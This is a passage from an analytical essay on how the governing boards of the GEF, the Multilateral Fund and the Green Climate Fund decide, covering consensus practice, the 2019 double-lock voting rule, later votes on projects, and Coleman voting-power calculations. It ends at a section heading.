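*Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit, 2004) reports that the Council held no formal votes between 1994 and 2004. The evidence for later years is less direct. The GEF still describes the Council as deciding by consensus, and the published meeting summaries would record any formal vote country by country. No such vote appears to have come to light, so the double-weighted majority rule has probably never decided anything on its own.

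The procedure discourages members from calling for a vote. A member who wants one has to put the proposal in writing, and the Council can normally vote on it only at its next meeting, about six months later. In the meantime, members have a strong incentive to look for a compromise, and those who expect to lose can look for allies.

Jakobeit, drawing on work by the political economist Ngaire Woods, argues that the rule matters anyway because members estimate how a vote would go. Members of the Multilateral Fund may do the same. Under the two counts, 80 poor countries could block a decision, so their objection is harder to ignore than the same objection from three.

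This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Jakobeit wrote for the German development ministry, which wanted to introduce double majorities at the World Bank, and relied partly on conversations with staff. A simpler explanation for the lack of votes could be that some of the most divisive questions never come to a vote in the Council. The parties to the environmental treaties set the priorities that the Council must follow, and the donors decide how much money to give.

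Whoever decides that the members have reached consensus also has some power. World Bank and UN officials disagreed about what consensus meant. At the Bank, a chair could declare it when most of the board seemed content, while UN bodies expected near unanimity. In 1992, the GEF's chairman, who came from the Bank, announced that members had agreed on the new body's legal basis, but UN Development Programme staff disputed this.

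This helps to explain why the hardest issue in the 1994 negotiations was who would chair the Council. Donors wanted the chief executive to run the meetings, and developing countries wanted a chair elected from the members. They agreed to split the job. The chief executive leads discussions on projects and the use of funds, an elected co-chair leads those on evaluation, senior appointments and the budget, and the two share the rest. The elected post alternates each year between recipient and non-recipient members. The chief executive, a professional appointed by the whole Council, therefore judges whether there is consensus on the decisions that matter most to recipients.

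A June 2025 meeting shows how consensus works in routine decisions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025) describes the Council's discussion of a package of 14 projects and programmes worth $190.9 million. Many members complained that too much of the money went through a few agencies. One questioned projects in a country that does not qualify for development aid, and another wanted more for the Pacific. The Council approved the entire package, subject to these comments and any others that members sent in over the following month. This process lets a member who dislikes one project record an objection without holding up money for 35 countries, and very few members would want to hold it up.

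### The Resource Allocation Framework

A dispute in the mid-2000s over how to divide grants put more pressure on this system. Until then, recipient countries had competed for grants project by project. During the replenishment talks that ended in 2002, donors asked the GEF to divide the money by formula instead, and the United States pushed hardest for the change. The resulting plan, the Resource Allocation Framework, covered biodiversity and climate change. It scored each country on the global benefits its projects could produce and on its past performance and policies. The World Bank's ratings of governments made up much of the second score.

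Many developing countries opposed the plan. They had spent years trying to reduce the World Bank's influence over the GEF, and now the Bank's ratings would help determine their grants. The formula also favoured countries with large emissions or many species. Those with the highest scores would get individual allocations, while most of the others would share a common pool.

Recipients made up a large majority of the members, and a little over 40 percent of members could have blocked the framework. The Council still adopted it in September 2005, apparently without a formal vote.

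One likely reason is that the recipients had different interests. Large countries such as China, India and Brazil could expect substantial allocations under the formula, whatever they thought of the principle, so 40 percent of the members might not have held out to the end. Another likely reason is that donors were about to negotiate how much to give for the next four years. If recipients had blocked the framework, they could not have counted on keeping the existing system at the same level of funding.

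They did get some protection. The framework set minimum amounts and capped what any one country could receive, and the Council ordered a midterm review. In 2010 the GEF replaced the framework with the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources, which it still uses. The new system gave every eligible country its own allocation, which addressed one of the small countries' main complaints, but the donors kept the principle of allocating money by formula.

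It is unclear how much of this the recipients owed to their votes. The minimum amounts and the later reform might have come anyway, since a formula that left dozens of countries with almost nothing would have embarrassed the GEF. But donors that needed the consent of 60 percent of the members could not write the formula solely to suit themselves and the largest recipients. The double-weighted majority probably helped the smaller countries get better terms, though it did not help them keep a system that the main donors wanted to end.

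## How does the Green Climate Fund's board decide when its two halves disagree?

The Multilateral Fund's committee and the GEF's Council have probably never held a formal vote. The Green Climate Fund's board has held at least three since 2021, so its record is the best evidence of how a board with equal numbers of donors and recipients acts when its members cannot agree.

The fund pays for projects in developing countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions or help people adapt to climate change. Governments adopted its founding document, the Governing Instrument, in 2011 under the UN climate convention, and the fund started with $10.3 billion. As at the other two funds, outside organisations such as development banks and UN agencies propose the projects and carry them out.

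Twelve of the board's 24 members come from developed countries and twelve from developing countries. Each member has an alternate. Two co-chairs, one from each half, run the meetings. Many members speak for a group of countries. One seat in the developing half belongs to the least developed countries, of which there were 47 in 2019, and another to small island states. The developing half also includes China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, so it contains a much wider range of interests than the developed half.

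The Governing Instrument requires the board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for when members have exhausted all efforts to reach it. The board took eight years to develop that procedure.

### A veto for every member

Until July 2019, any one of the 24 board members could stop any decision by objecting, without explaining why. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* gives two examples. In 2017 the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay. In 2018 the United States blocked a project in China, although it had failed to pay $2 billion it had promised the fund.

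A veto could also change a project's terms. At the Bahrain meeting where the board turned down the Chinese project, developed-country members questioned whether another project should get a grant instead of a loan, and the board approved $2 million of the $9.8 million requested. Liberia's board member was still citing the case a year later, according to *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019).

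As at the Multilateral Fund, blocking decisions helped recipients who wanted to keep existing terms, such as the rules on who could receive grants, but didn't help those who needed money for a project. Developing countries therefore had reasons both to end the veto and to keep it.

Members with few staff had a further reason to keep the veto. The Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019) summarises an argument from a member who considered the new voting rule a concession by countries that felt safe under the old one. This member said that developing-country members could not study the large volume of board papers and often noticed a serious problem only at the meeting. A member who finds a problem that late has no time to find allies, but can use a veto alone.

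### Five years of argument

Donors made the first serious proposal for a voting rule in 2014, while the fund was preparing to collect its first contributions. These developed-country members wanted votes to reflect how much each country paid. Developing-country members rejected this because they held that every member of an equal board should have an equal say (Bose 2019, *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting*). Bose covered the fund for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sympathises with developing countries, but the fund's official report confirms the main points of the later negotiations.

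The board then asked its staff for alternatives. The Green Climate Fund's *Decision-Making Procedure for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015) compared the voting systems of other international funds and organisations. The board received the paper in February 2015. The staff had to bring the question back in June, and members still did not agree on a rule.

By 2018 the fund's first money was running out and it needed a replenishment. Developed countries wanted a voting rule and a few other policies in place before the replenishment began. The board's July meeting ended without agreement on how to start raising money, and Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the board never got to the funding proposals, worth nearly $1 billion. Some donors and newspapers began speaking of a "governance crisis".

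Canada's Sue Szabo told the board that an internet search for the fund would turn up stories about a crisis, and that senior people in her government were asking what the board was doing about it. Developing-country members disputed that there was a crisis. Egypt's Wael Aboulmagd said nobody had shown the missing rule to be a significant problem. Brazil's Reinaldo Salgado agreed it was not the fund's central problem, but added that a single member should not be able to veto decisions.

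People involved told Bose that by the time the board met in Songdo, South Korea, in July 2019, donors had made the voting rule a condition for new money. Some of the countries most exposed to climate change also wanted the rule because they expected it to speed up funding. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran held out longest. The donors had leverage because the fund would soon have run out of money to distribute without a replenishment. But they needed everyone's consent to end the consensus requirement, so each holdout could also demand something in return.

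### The bargain of July 2019

The co-chairs, from Sudan and the United Kingdom, proposed that a decision should need two-thirds of the whole board and two-thirds of each half. Members suggested several other thresholds. The table shows what each would have required with all 24 members voting.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the board and of each half (co-chairs) | 16, with 8 from each half | 5 from the same half |
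| Three-quarters of the board (United States) | 18 | 7 from anywhere |
| 19 members | 19 | 6 from anywhere |
| Four-fifths of the board and of each half | 20, with 10 from each half | 3 from the same half |
| Four-fifths of the board, unless 4 from one half object (adopted) | 20 | 4 from the same half, or 5 from anywhere |

A voting rule with a higher percentage can be easier to satisfy. If the three-quarters majority that the United States asked for applied only to the board as a whole, it would have taken seven members to block a decision, compared with five under the co-chairs' rule of two-thirds in each half. Some members made the same point about other UN climate bodies, which use a higher threshold but don't count the two halves separately.

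Rich and poor countries did not take opposite sides on the threshold. China and France both preferred a low one. Aboulmagd wanted any three members of one half to be able to block a policy decision, which only the rule requiring four-fifths of each half would have allowed. A group of members from both halves supported requiring 19 votes, which would have guaranteed a majority in each half without counting the halves separately.

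On the last evening of the meeting, the co-chairs sent eight members out of the room to negotiate the voting rule. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Uruguay and Armenia represented the developing countries, and France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States represented the developed ones. The board adopted their text by consensus as decision B.23/03 at three in the morning on 9 July, and one member said this consensus showed that the board did not need a voting rule.

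Under this rule, a proposal passes if at least four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless four or more developed-country members or four or more developing-country members vote against it. The British co-chair called this a "double lock". When all 24 members vote, four-fifths comes to 19.2, so a proposal needs 20 votes.

The second requirement, which limits opposition within each half, changes the result only when exactly four members vote against a proposal and all four come from the same half. If all 24 members voted and two of the four opponents came from each half, the proposal would pass by 20 votes to 4. A fifth opponent would defeat it under the four-fifths test alone. Three opponents can block a proposal only if at least ten of the other members do not vote.

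Four votes from one half can also block a decision on the Multilateral Fund's committee, but there they are a majority of a group of seven, while at the Green Climate Fund they are only a third of a group of twelve. A vote at the Green Climate Fund can therefore settle a dispute between one to three members and nearly everyone else, like those that had blocked the projects in China, Argentina and Paraguay, but not a dispute in which most of one half opposes most of the other.

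Both sides got much of what they wanted. Donors got a way to vote, which gave them a reason to contribute again. Developing countries kept one vote per member, regardless of how much each country pays, and raised the voting threshold from two-thirds to four-fifths. The least developed countries gained less, since their one member needs three allies to block a decision and none of the eight negotiators represented them.

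### What the board may not vote on

The developing countries also won a list of matters on which the board still needs consensus. The most important is any policy that would exclude particular developing countries from using certain financial instruments (grants, loans, guarantees or investments in shares) or terms.

Salgado explained that this mattered because, at other institutions, some of the same developed countries had led efforts to deny grants to a group of developing countries, arguing that those countries remained eligible because they could still borrow. Under the new voting rule alone, the donors could have done the same at the Green Climate Fund by winning over most of the poorer recipients, who might expect more grants for themselves if Brazil or China could only take loans. The countries denied grants would then have needed four votes to stop it, but with the exclusion in place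 they need only one.

This protection has two limits. At one member's request, the co-chairs read into the record that the exclusion covers only provisions that explicitly prevent a country from using an instrument or term. The board could still vote on a general policy that made grants harder for some countries to get without barring them. The exclusion also applies only to policies, not to single projects. At the same meeting, members argued over a programme for women farmers in Ghana with $18.5 million in loans and $1.5 million in grants. Several developing-country members thought such vulnerable people should get grants. If a dispute like that came to a vote, the exclusion would not stop the majority from approving the loans.

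Donors face a restriction too. The board cannot vote to let contributors earmark their money for particular regions or sectors, so any one member can block it. Saudi Arabia's Ayman Shasly had asked for this restriction.

The board also needs consensus to close the fund, move its headquarters, change its rules of procedure or alter its arrangements with the annual conference of the climate convention's members. In most cases, it may not vote on decisions it makes by correspondence between meetings.

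The board also needs consensus to change the voting procedure. A single member can therefore stop donors from replacing the equal votes adopted in 2019 with weighted ones, or developing countries from lowering the threshold, even if it proves too high to be useful. Some members wanted the board to review the procedure after three years, but the co-chairs dropped that idea from the draft.

### Who decides that talks have failed?

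Before the board can vote, somebody has to decide that it has exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. How to decide this was one of the most contested points in 2019. Some members were willing to rely on the co-chairs' common sense, but others wanted an objective checklist because they were writing rules for future boards whose co-chairs they could not know.

The final text gives the decision to the co-chairs, who must act jointly and first consult every member and alternate. They should consider how much the matter has been discussed, whether it came up at earlier meetings, how many members still object, and whether the fund urgently needs a decision. They also have to consider whether the objectors could register their disagreement in a milder way. A member can state a reservation, ask for its position to be recorded, or leave the room while the others agree, as one member did during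 the election of a co-chair. One member pointed out that these options work better for projects than for policies, because a country that disowns a policy is still subject to it.

The co-chairs come from different halves and must act together, so either can delay a vote by disagreeing. If they agree but a member objects to their finding, the board votes on the finding, and four-fifths of those voting must confirm it.

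### The vote of 2021

The first test came at an online meeting in June 2021, when the board was considering a new framework for measuring the results of its projects. It had first discussed the framework in March. Members from both halves said they could not accept the draft. The United States' member, Mathew Haarsager, then declared that the board had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus and asked the co-chairs to confirm this.

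The co-chairs, from France and Mexico, asked three members from each half to try again to reach consensus. When the six returned, the developing-country members reported progress and asked for more time. The developed-country members replied that the group had been asked to reach consensus and had not done so. The co-chairs concluded that efforts to reach consensus were not yet exhausted. Developed-country members objected, and if the co-chairs had changed their minds, the framework could have gone to a vote.

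The two sides now disagreed about whether the board could vote on this finding. Aboulmagd argued that the right to challenge the co-chairs applied only if they had found that talks were over. The fund's lawyers advised that a member could challenge either finding, because the text refers to a "determination" without saying which kind. Members from Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Egypt, Liberia and Argentina protested, but the co-chairs followed the advice and called a vote.

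*Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* (Bose, 2021) reports that twelve members supported the co-chairs' finding that the board should keep talking, eight opposed it and four abstained. Excluding abstentions, support was 60 percent, short of the 80 percent needed. The board therefore did not confirm the finding. Nor did it decide that talks were over, because the co-chairs had never said they were. The French co-chair said the vote showed that the board was divided, and sent the small group back to work.

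The group settled its differences, and the board adopted the framework by consensus on the last day. The Green Climate Fund's *Integrated results management framework and results tracking tool* (2021) dates the adoption to 1 July and states that the board would not use the new indicators to decide which projects are eligible. Recipients worried about new conditions on funding had reason to welcome this limit.

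It is unclear what the developed countries would have gained from a vote on the framework, since six developing-country members spoke against the lawyers' reading and four votes from their half would have defeated the draft. Perhaps the developed countries doubted that enough members would openly vote against it, or wanted to put pressure on the negotiators. Any such pressure may have worked, since the group found a compromise within days. But the group might have found one without it, as the developing-country members said they only needed more time.

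The procedure was at fault, because four-fifths of those voting must confirm a finding, so more than a fifth of them can reject it, whichever way the finding goes. In 2019 members had discussed a lower threshold for these challenges, including a simple majority, which would have confirmed the co-chairs' finding by 12 votes to 8. Aboulmagd told the board that the clause was supposed to prevent a veto but now permitted one.

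Aboulmagd, Shasly and Haarsager, who disagreed about the clause, had all belonged to the group of eight that finished the text in 2019. At the 2019 meeting, one member asked the board to agree that the fund's lawyers would interpret the procedure in future, and another replied that this was the board's job. The board adopted the text without settling the question. In 2021 the African members called the legal advice "incorrect" and asked the board to confirm that members may challenge only a finding that talks have failed. They also complained that the co-chairs had raised the matter in meetings of each half instead of consulting every member as the procedure requires.

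### The votes on projects

The rule worked more smoothly when one country stood alone. In July 2024 the African Development Bank asked for $151 million, about $91 million in grants and the rest in loans, to help farmers and herders in Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and South Sudan cope with climate change. *UPDATES* (2024), from the observers' network GCF Watch, describes two separate objections to the project, which the fund calls FP239.

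Sweden's member wanted the bank to submit studies of political instability in the region and a plan for monitoring the work before receiving any money. Members from Mali and the Gambia thought these conditions were unrealistic and wanted help for the countries instead. The fund's staff promised that help, and everyone accepted the conditions. Sweden could no longer block a project alone, but the board still preferred negotiating with Sweden to outvoting it.

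The United States objected for a different reason. Its federal policy forbids support for countries that it considers involved in human trafficking, and some of the five countries were on its list, so no change to the project could have resolved the objection. A co-chair announced that the board had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus, and the members voted. The Green Climate Fund's *Thirty-ninth meeting of the GCF Board (B.39)* (2024) records 23 votes in favour, one against and no abstentions.

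Five years earlier, the same objection would have ended the project. This was an easy case, though, because the United States objected alone and may not have cared much about winning. In 2021 it had refused to support an energy project that included Ethiopia, because of the humanitarian crisis there, but had let the other members approve it. In 2024, voting let the American member oppose a project, as federal policy required, without depriving five countries of the money. The United States withdrew from the fund in 2026.

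GCF Watch describes the co-chairs asking members for their votes one by one. Under the procedure, members should vote simultaneously, so that nobody can wait to see what the others do. Voting in turn made no difference with 23 members on one side, but it could matter in a closer vote, particularly for a small country that does not want to be the first to oppose a donor.

The board held a closer vote in October 2025, on €21 million for a project by Germany's development agency in the Guiriko region of Burkina Faso. The Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions* give the result as 18 in favour, 2 against and 3 abstentions, without names or reasons. The board did not count the abstentions, and the Multilateral Fund's committee wouldn't have either. Eighteen is 90 percent of the 20 members who voted for or against, but 78 percent of the 23 who took part, so the project would have failed if the three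 who abstained had voted against it.

Absent members do not count either. Before the board adopted the rule, one member warned that the board often makes decisions on the last afternoon of a meeting, after some members, often from developing countries, have left to catch flights. Four developing-country members can block a policy only if they or their alternates are still in the room.

The member who warned about the flights also predicted that the board would vote more often than other international bodies, because all its members have equal influence. The board seems to have voted more often than the other two funds, but votes remain rare. At its meetings of July 2024, October 2025 and March 2026, it approved 57 projects, two of them by vote. The possibility of a vote may have persuaded some lone objectors to give way. The figures do not show how often, and they also leave out any project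 that its sponsors withdrew because they expected to lose.

For appointments, the procedure provides for a secret ballot, which continues until one candidate has two-thirds of the votes. The board must then confirm the result by consensus, so in principle one member can still block the winner. In March 2026 the board used the same method to choose the locations of its regional offices, over which developing countries were competing. It chose Panama City, Amman, Nairobi and Abidjan. The Green Climate Fund's *Board decisions* describe the ballot as a one-off that sets no precedent.

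## How much power does each rule give a country that pays nothing?

On the Multilateral Fund's committee and the Green Climate Fund's board, a member from a country that pays nothing has the same voting power as a member from the largest donor. But most countries that pay nothing have no seat of their own, and equal voting power may be of little use on a board that can hardly pass anything.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, published as a book chapter in 1971), the sociologist James Coleman measured voting power by counting every possible pattern of yes and no votes in a body once. The body's power to act is the share of all patterns in which the proposal passes. A member's blocking power is the share of passing patterns that would fail if that member switched from yes to no. Its initiating power is the share of failing patterns that would pass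 if that member switched from no to yes.

### Three members and eight patterns

Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives the example of a council in which A has 48 percent of the votes, B has 37 percent and C has 15 percent. A proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. The three members can vote yes or no in eight combinations, and the proposal passes in the four where at least two vote yes. The council's power to act is therefore 50 percent.

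A's support is essential in two of the four passing patterns, those in which only A and B or only A and C support the proposal. In the other two, B and C have enough votes without A, so A's blocking power is 50 percent. A could make the proposal pass by adding its support in two of the four failing patterns, those in which only B or only C supports it, so A's initiating power is also 50 percent. C has the same blocking and initiating power as A, although it has less than a third of A's votes.

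A higher threshold changes the picture.

| Votes needed | Patterns that pass | A: blocking / initiating | B: blocking / initiating | C: blocking / initiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4 of 8 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| 60 percent | 3 of 8 | 100% / 60% | 33% / 20% | 33% / 20% |
| 70 percent | 2 of 8 | 100% / 33% | 100% / 33% | 0 / 0 |
| All | 1 of 8 | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% |

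At a 70 percent threshold, C still has 15 percent of the votes, but they never affect the result. Under unanimity, each member can block any proposal, but it can make a failing proposal pass by changing its vote in only one of the seven voting patterns where proposals fail, the one where the other two members already support it.

For any member, the number of passing vote patterns it can defeat by switching to no equals the number of failing patterns it can pass by switching to yes. A member's blocking power is that number divided by the number of patterns that pass, and its initiating power is the same number divided by the number that fail. If few patterns pass under a rule, every member has more power to block than to initiate, whether or not it pays.

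The founders of the IMF argued over this trade-off. The United States, which then had 33 percent of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that the rule would limit America's power to make changes as much as it increased its power to block them. Leech (2002) notes in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* that the Americans kept their veto because they did not trust the new institutions.

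### Counting the two equal boards

If every member votes for or against, any five members, or any four from the same group, can defeat a proposal on either board. The passing patterns are therefore simplest to count by the number of opponents.

| Members against | Multilateral Fund (7 + 7) | Green Climate Fund (12 + 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 14 | 24 |
| Two | 91 | 276 |
| Three | 364 | 2,024 |
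| Four, from both groups | 931 | 9,636 |
| Patterns that pass | 1,401 | 11,961 |
| All possible patterns | 16,384 | 16,777,216 |

There are 1,001 ways to choose four opponents from the 14 members of the Multilateral Fund's committee. All four are recipients in 35 of these and donors in another 35, which leaves 931 that include both. For the Green Climate Fund, there are 10,626 ways to choose four opponents. All four are recipients in 495 of these and donors in another 495, which leaves 9,636 that include both.

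A member's yes vote is essential when four others oppose the proposal without defeating it, or when the only opponents are three others from the member's own group. On the Multilateral Fund's committee, there are 715 ways to choose four opponents from the 13 other members. In 50 of these, all four belong to one group and defeat the proposal, which leaves 665. There are 20 ways to choose three opponents from the member's own group, which brings the total to 685. For the Green Climate Fund, the corresponding counts are 8,030 and 165, for a total of 8,195.

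| | Multilateral Fund | Green Climate Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Board's power to act | 1,401 / 16,384 = 8.6% | 11,961 / 16,777,216 = 0.07% |
| One member's blocking power | 685 / 1,401 = 49% | 8,195 / 11,961 = 69% |
| One member's initiating power | 685 / 14,983 = 4.6% | 8,195 / 16,765,255 = 0.05% |

The difference comes from board size, since four opponents are a much smaller share of a group of twelve than of seven. Coleman found something similar at the UN Security Council, which had very little power to act under its original rules and even less after it gained members.

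Both rules make it much easier for recipients to block a proposal than to pass one. Even if all the recipients vote for a proposal, they need support from four of the seven donors on the Multilateral Fund's committee, or nine of the twelve at the Green Climate Fund. Half of the possible combinations of yes and no votes among donors would pass the proposal at the first fund, but only 299 of 4,096, or about 7 percent, would at the second.

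Small details of wording can matter a lot at such high thresholds. Before the Green Climate Fund adopted its rule, a member asked whether four-fifths of 24 meant 19 or 20 votes, according to the fund's report of the meeting. If 19 votes were enough, 41,001 patterns would pass, more than three times as many as under the actual requirement of 20.

An empty seat matters less. The United States stayed away from the fund's first board meeting after President Donald Trump cancelled $4 billion in American pledges, changemakr.asia reported. With 23 members voting, a proposal needs 19 votes, so it still passes with four votes against it unless all four come from the same half of the board.

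### Why the GEF needs its own calculation

GEF members have unequal power because the voting rule counts contributions as well as countries. Napel points out that some rules, including the one in the Council of the European Union, cannot be reduced to a single list of voting weights. The GEF's double-majority rule can't be either, so a full calculation would need each donor's cumulative payments and would produce a different result for each donor.

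Counting countries alone, a proposal needs the support of 112 of the 186 members, so one country's vote is decisive only when exactly 111 of the other 185 support the proposal. If each country is equally likely to support a proposal or not, about 0.33 percent of possible voting patterns pass it. A country that pays nothing then has blocking power of about 22 percent and initiating power of about 0.07 percent. The count by money can only reduce its initiating power, because some proposals with enough countries behind them would still lack enough support from donors.

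A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, offers a more hopeful assessment of what a double majority could do for developing countries at the IMF. Large creditors would keep a veto, but they would also need the support of a majority of countries, so developing countries could bargain over their votes. Coleman's measures leave out such bargaining. At the GEF, a country with almost no chance of deciding a vote might still get something in return for its support, particularly if it can bring a few dozen others with it.

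### Members do not toss coins

Counting every voting pattern once assumes that each member votes by tossing a coin. Leech defends this assumption as a description of members' right to vote either way, not of how they behave. Coleman also accepted that the analysis could not predict behaviour by itself.

The assumption that members vote as if tossing coins is plainly wrong as a description of behaviour. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it on American and European election results and rejected it, because close results in large electorates were much rarer than coin-tossing would produce. Those were mostly elections with thousands or millions of voters, so they are weak evidence about a board of 24 diplomats. But the Green Climate Fund's own record also contradicts the assumption. Its board approved 57 projects at three recent meetings, which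 could hardly happen if each project had only the one in 1,400 chance of passing that coin-tossing implies.

Suppose instead that each member has a nine in ten chance of supporting a proposal, still independently of the others. This is only an illustration, but it shows how much the results depend on the assumed chance of support.

| | Multilateral Fund, even chance | Multilateral Fund, nine in ten | Green Climate Fund, even chance | Green Climate Fund, nine in ten |
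|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal passes | 8.6% | 99% | 0.07% | 90% |
| One member's blocking power | 49% | 3% | 69% | 13% |
| One member's initiating power | 4.6% | 28% | 0.05% | 13% |

Blocking power falls because most proposals now pass with votes to spare. When members vote by coin toss, about four-fifths of the passing vote patterns at the Green Climate Fund have exactly four opponents, so one member switching to no often defeats them. The GEF's 22 percent is high for the same reason. Initiating power rises because the few proposals that now fail do so narrowly. On the Multilateral Fund's committee, it rises above blocking power.

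So the percentages alone do not prove that a recipient has more power to block a proposal than to pass one. The number of allies it needs is better evidence, because that doesn't depend on how often members agree. To block a proposal, a recipient on either equal board needs three others from its group, while a country at the GEF needs 74 others.

The illustration still leaves out voting blocs. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) treats the preferences of EU governments as similar, because one country's support for a law makes support from others more likely. Members of the funds' boards also consult within their halves before they vote. If each half always voted as one, either board would have only four possible voting patterns, and the proposal would pass in one of them, when both halves vote yes. Each half would have a complete veto and initiating power of one in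 three, and the difference between the two funds would disappear.

Countries that form a bloc can have more or less power together than they had separately. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the result often depends on whether their votes mattered most when they agreed or when they opposed one another. A country that always votes with its bloc also gives up the chance to side with the donors. It can then influence only what the bloc decides, and a small country may have little say in that.

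### From a seat to a country

On the Multilateral Fund's committee, a recipient has its 49 percent blocking power only while it holds a seat, which for a typical recipient is about one year in twenty-one. The rest of the time, members from its region cannot block a decision for it on their own. Africa, for example, never has more than three seats, so African members always need an ally from another region. The committee reserves no seat for the poorest countries.

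The Green Climate Fund reserves one board seat for the least developed countries, but 47 of them were sharing it in 2019. When the board was about to adopt its voting rule, Liberia's Jeremiah Sokan, speaking for these countries, complained that blocking a decision would take them four times the effort, Bose reports. A regional group with three seats would need one ally to reach the four votes needed to block a decision, while the least developed countries would need three. The fund's report records the conclusion that they would depend on the goodwill of other members.

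Egypt proposed letting any three members of one half of the board block a policy. This would have helped the least developed countries a little, since their single seat would have needed only two allies. It would have helped the regional groups more, because a group with three seats could have blocked a policy alone. Some of the poorest countries also belong to those groups and can be heard there, so the single seat is not their only way to influence the board.

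Leech describes a method from Coleman's later work for measuring a member's power inside a group that votes as one. It multiplies the member's power within the group by the group's power in the larger body. If the 47 countries decided by simple majority how their board member should vote, each country's vote would be decisive within the group about 12 percent of the time. Multiplying this by the seat's blocking power of 69 percent gives each country a blocking power of about 8 percent, compared with 69 percent for a country with its own seat. The calculation assumes coin-tossing in both votes, and the group may not vote in this way at all, but it gives a rough idea of how much power a country can lose by sharing a seat.

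Sharing a seat can increase a small country's power. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) studied the shared seats on the IMF's board, where votes depend mainly on economic size. Countries with small voting shares, such as Guatemala and Colombia, gained power from their constituencies, while France, the United Kingdom and Italy lost some power. *Uneven patterns of governance* (2006) considered factors other than votes and concluded that the IMF's board represents some countries more effectively than others, partly because constituencies differ in size, shared interests and distribution of power. The least developed countries at the Green Climate Fund share many interests, which should help them, but 47 governments are a lot for one person to consult before a meeting.

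The GEF does better on this point because every country keeps its own vote even when it shares a seat, so none has to wait for a turn. A very small country might prefer this weak but permanent vote to a much stronger one that it can use only once in a generation.

### Small islands against Saudi Arabia

Under the Green Climate Fund's old consensus rule, the small island states could veto any decision through their single seat. They still wanted a voting rule, even though it would take that veto away.

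*Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019), a Climate Home News report, describes the argument at a board meeting early that year. Ronald Jumeau of Seychelles, speaking for the small islands, said the effects of climate change were getting worse for them every day. He wanted the most efficient procedure possible, because slow decisions hurt vulnerable countries most. Saudi Arabia's Ayman Shasly opposed any kind of voting. "The voting system will do nothing but put you in an inferior position," he told other developing-country members, and warned that their capitals would influence how they voted.

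Both positions make sense in Coleman's terms. The small islands needed the board to approve money, so the other 23 members' vetoes could hurt them more than their own veto helped. Saudi Arabia had less to gain from faster grants and more to fear from policies it could no longer stop. As a compromise, Nicaragua's Paul Oquist suggested allowing votes on projects even if policies still needed consensus.

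At the time, the board was considering a two-thirds majority rule, which the co-chairs had proposed in July. The table compares that proposal with the veto and with the rule the board eventually adopted.

| Rule | Patterns that pass | One member's blocking power | One member's initiating power | Chance of passing if each member is 90 percent likely to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for every member | 1 | 100% | Almost zero | 8% |
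| Four-fifths, unless four from one half object | 11,961 | 69% | 0.05% | 90% |
| Two-thirds of the board and of each half | 630,436 | 42% | 1.6% | 99% |

If each member votes by coin toss, the adopted rule passes only about a fiftieth as many voting patterns as the two-thirds rule, which would seem a poor result for the small islands. If members usually agree, most of the benefit comes from ending the veto, and the choice between four-fifths and two-thirds matters much less. The second assumption fits the fund better, though it still overstates how much the veto obstructed decisions. At the meeting where Jumeau and Shasly disagreed, the board approved nine projects in one day, even though any member could have stopped them. The small islands therefore probably got most of the speed they could hope for from a voting rule. In exchange, they gave up their veto, and they now need three other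 developing countries to vote with them to block a proposal they cannot accept.

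## Does a vote count for much when donors can withhold money or leave?

A board can only vote on money that somebody has promised it. At all three funds, recipients cannot make donors promise more, and a donor can stop paying between rounds. In November 2026, for example, the Multilateral Fund's recipients could have refused the $695 million on offer but could not increase it. At the GEF and the Green Climate Fund, each donor also chooses its own contribution, which gives it something to bargain with.

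### The talks before the Council meets

The GEF's ninth replenishment covers the four years to June 2030. Its terms went to the Council, where any 75 of the 186 members could have blocked them in a formal vote. But contributors had already worked them out in meetings that began in February 2025. According to the Global Environment Facility's *GEF-9 Replenishment* page, recipients that give no money could send five observers to those meetings, one each for Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Central Asia, Latin America, and the small island states.

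The contributors negotiated policies as well as amounts. According to the Global Environment Facility's (GEF) *GEF-9 Financial Structure* (2025), once contributors agree on a target, GEF staff and the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee, consult each contributor separately about its pledge. Contributors confirm their pledges only at the last meeting, so a donor can argue for a policy before the others know how much it will pay.

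In June 2026 the Council received $3.9 billion in initial pledges and the accompanying policies as a single package. The policies included goals of using 25 percent of the money to attract private investment and directing 35 percent to the least developed countries and small islands. Germany's Niels Annen had said in an April press release from the Global Environment Facility that German priorities were "very well reflected". Several Council members regretted the size of the total pledges, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026), but the Council endorsed the package.

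The poorest recipients had reason to like the 35 percent goal, and the few recipients that contribute could negotiate as contributors. The others could have tried to organise 75 countries against the package, but by the time their votes counted, blocking it would have delayed money for their own projects.

The Green Climate Fund is more open at this stage. Its board decided in July 2026 to let all board members attend the meetings for the next replenishment (Chatterjee, 2026, *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*). Recipients can therefore at least object to a condition before donors attach money to it.

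### Earmarks instead of votes

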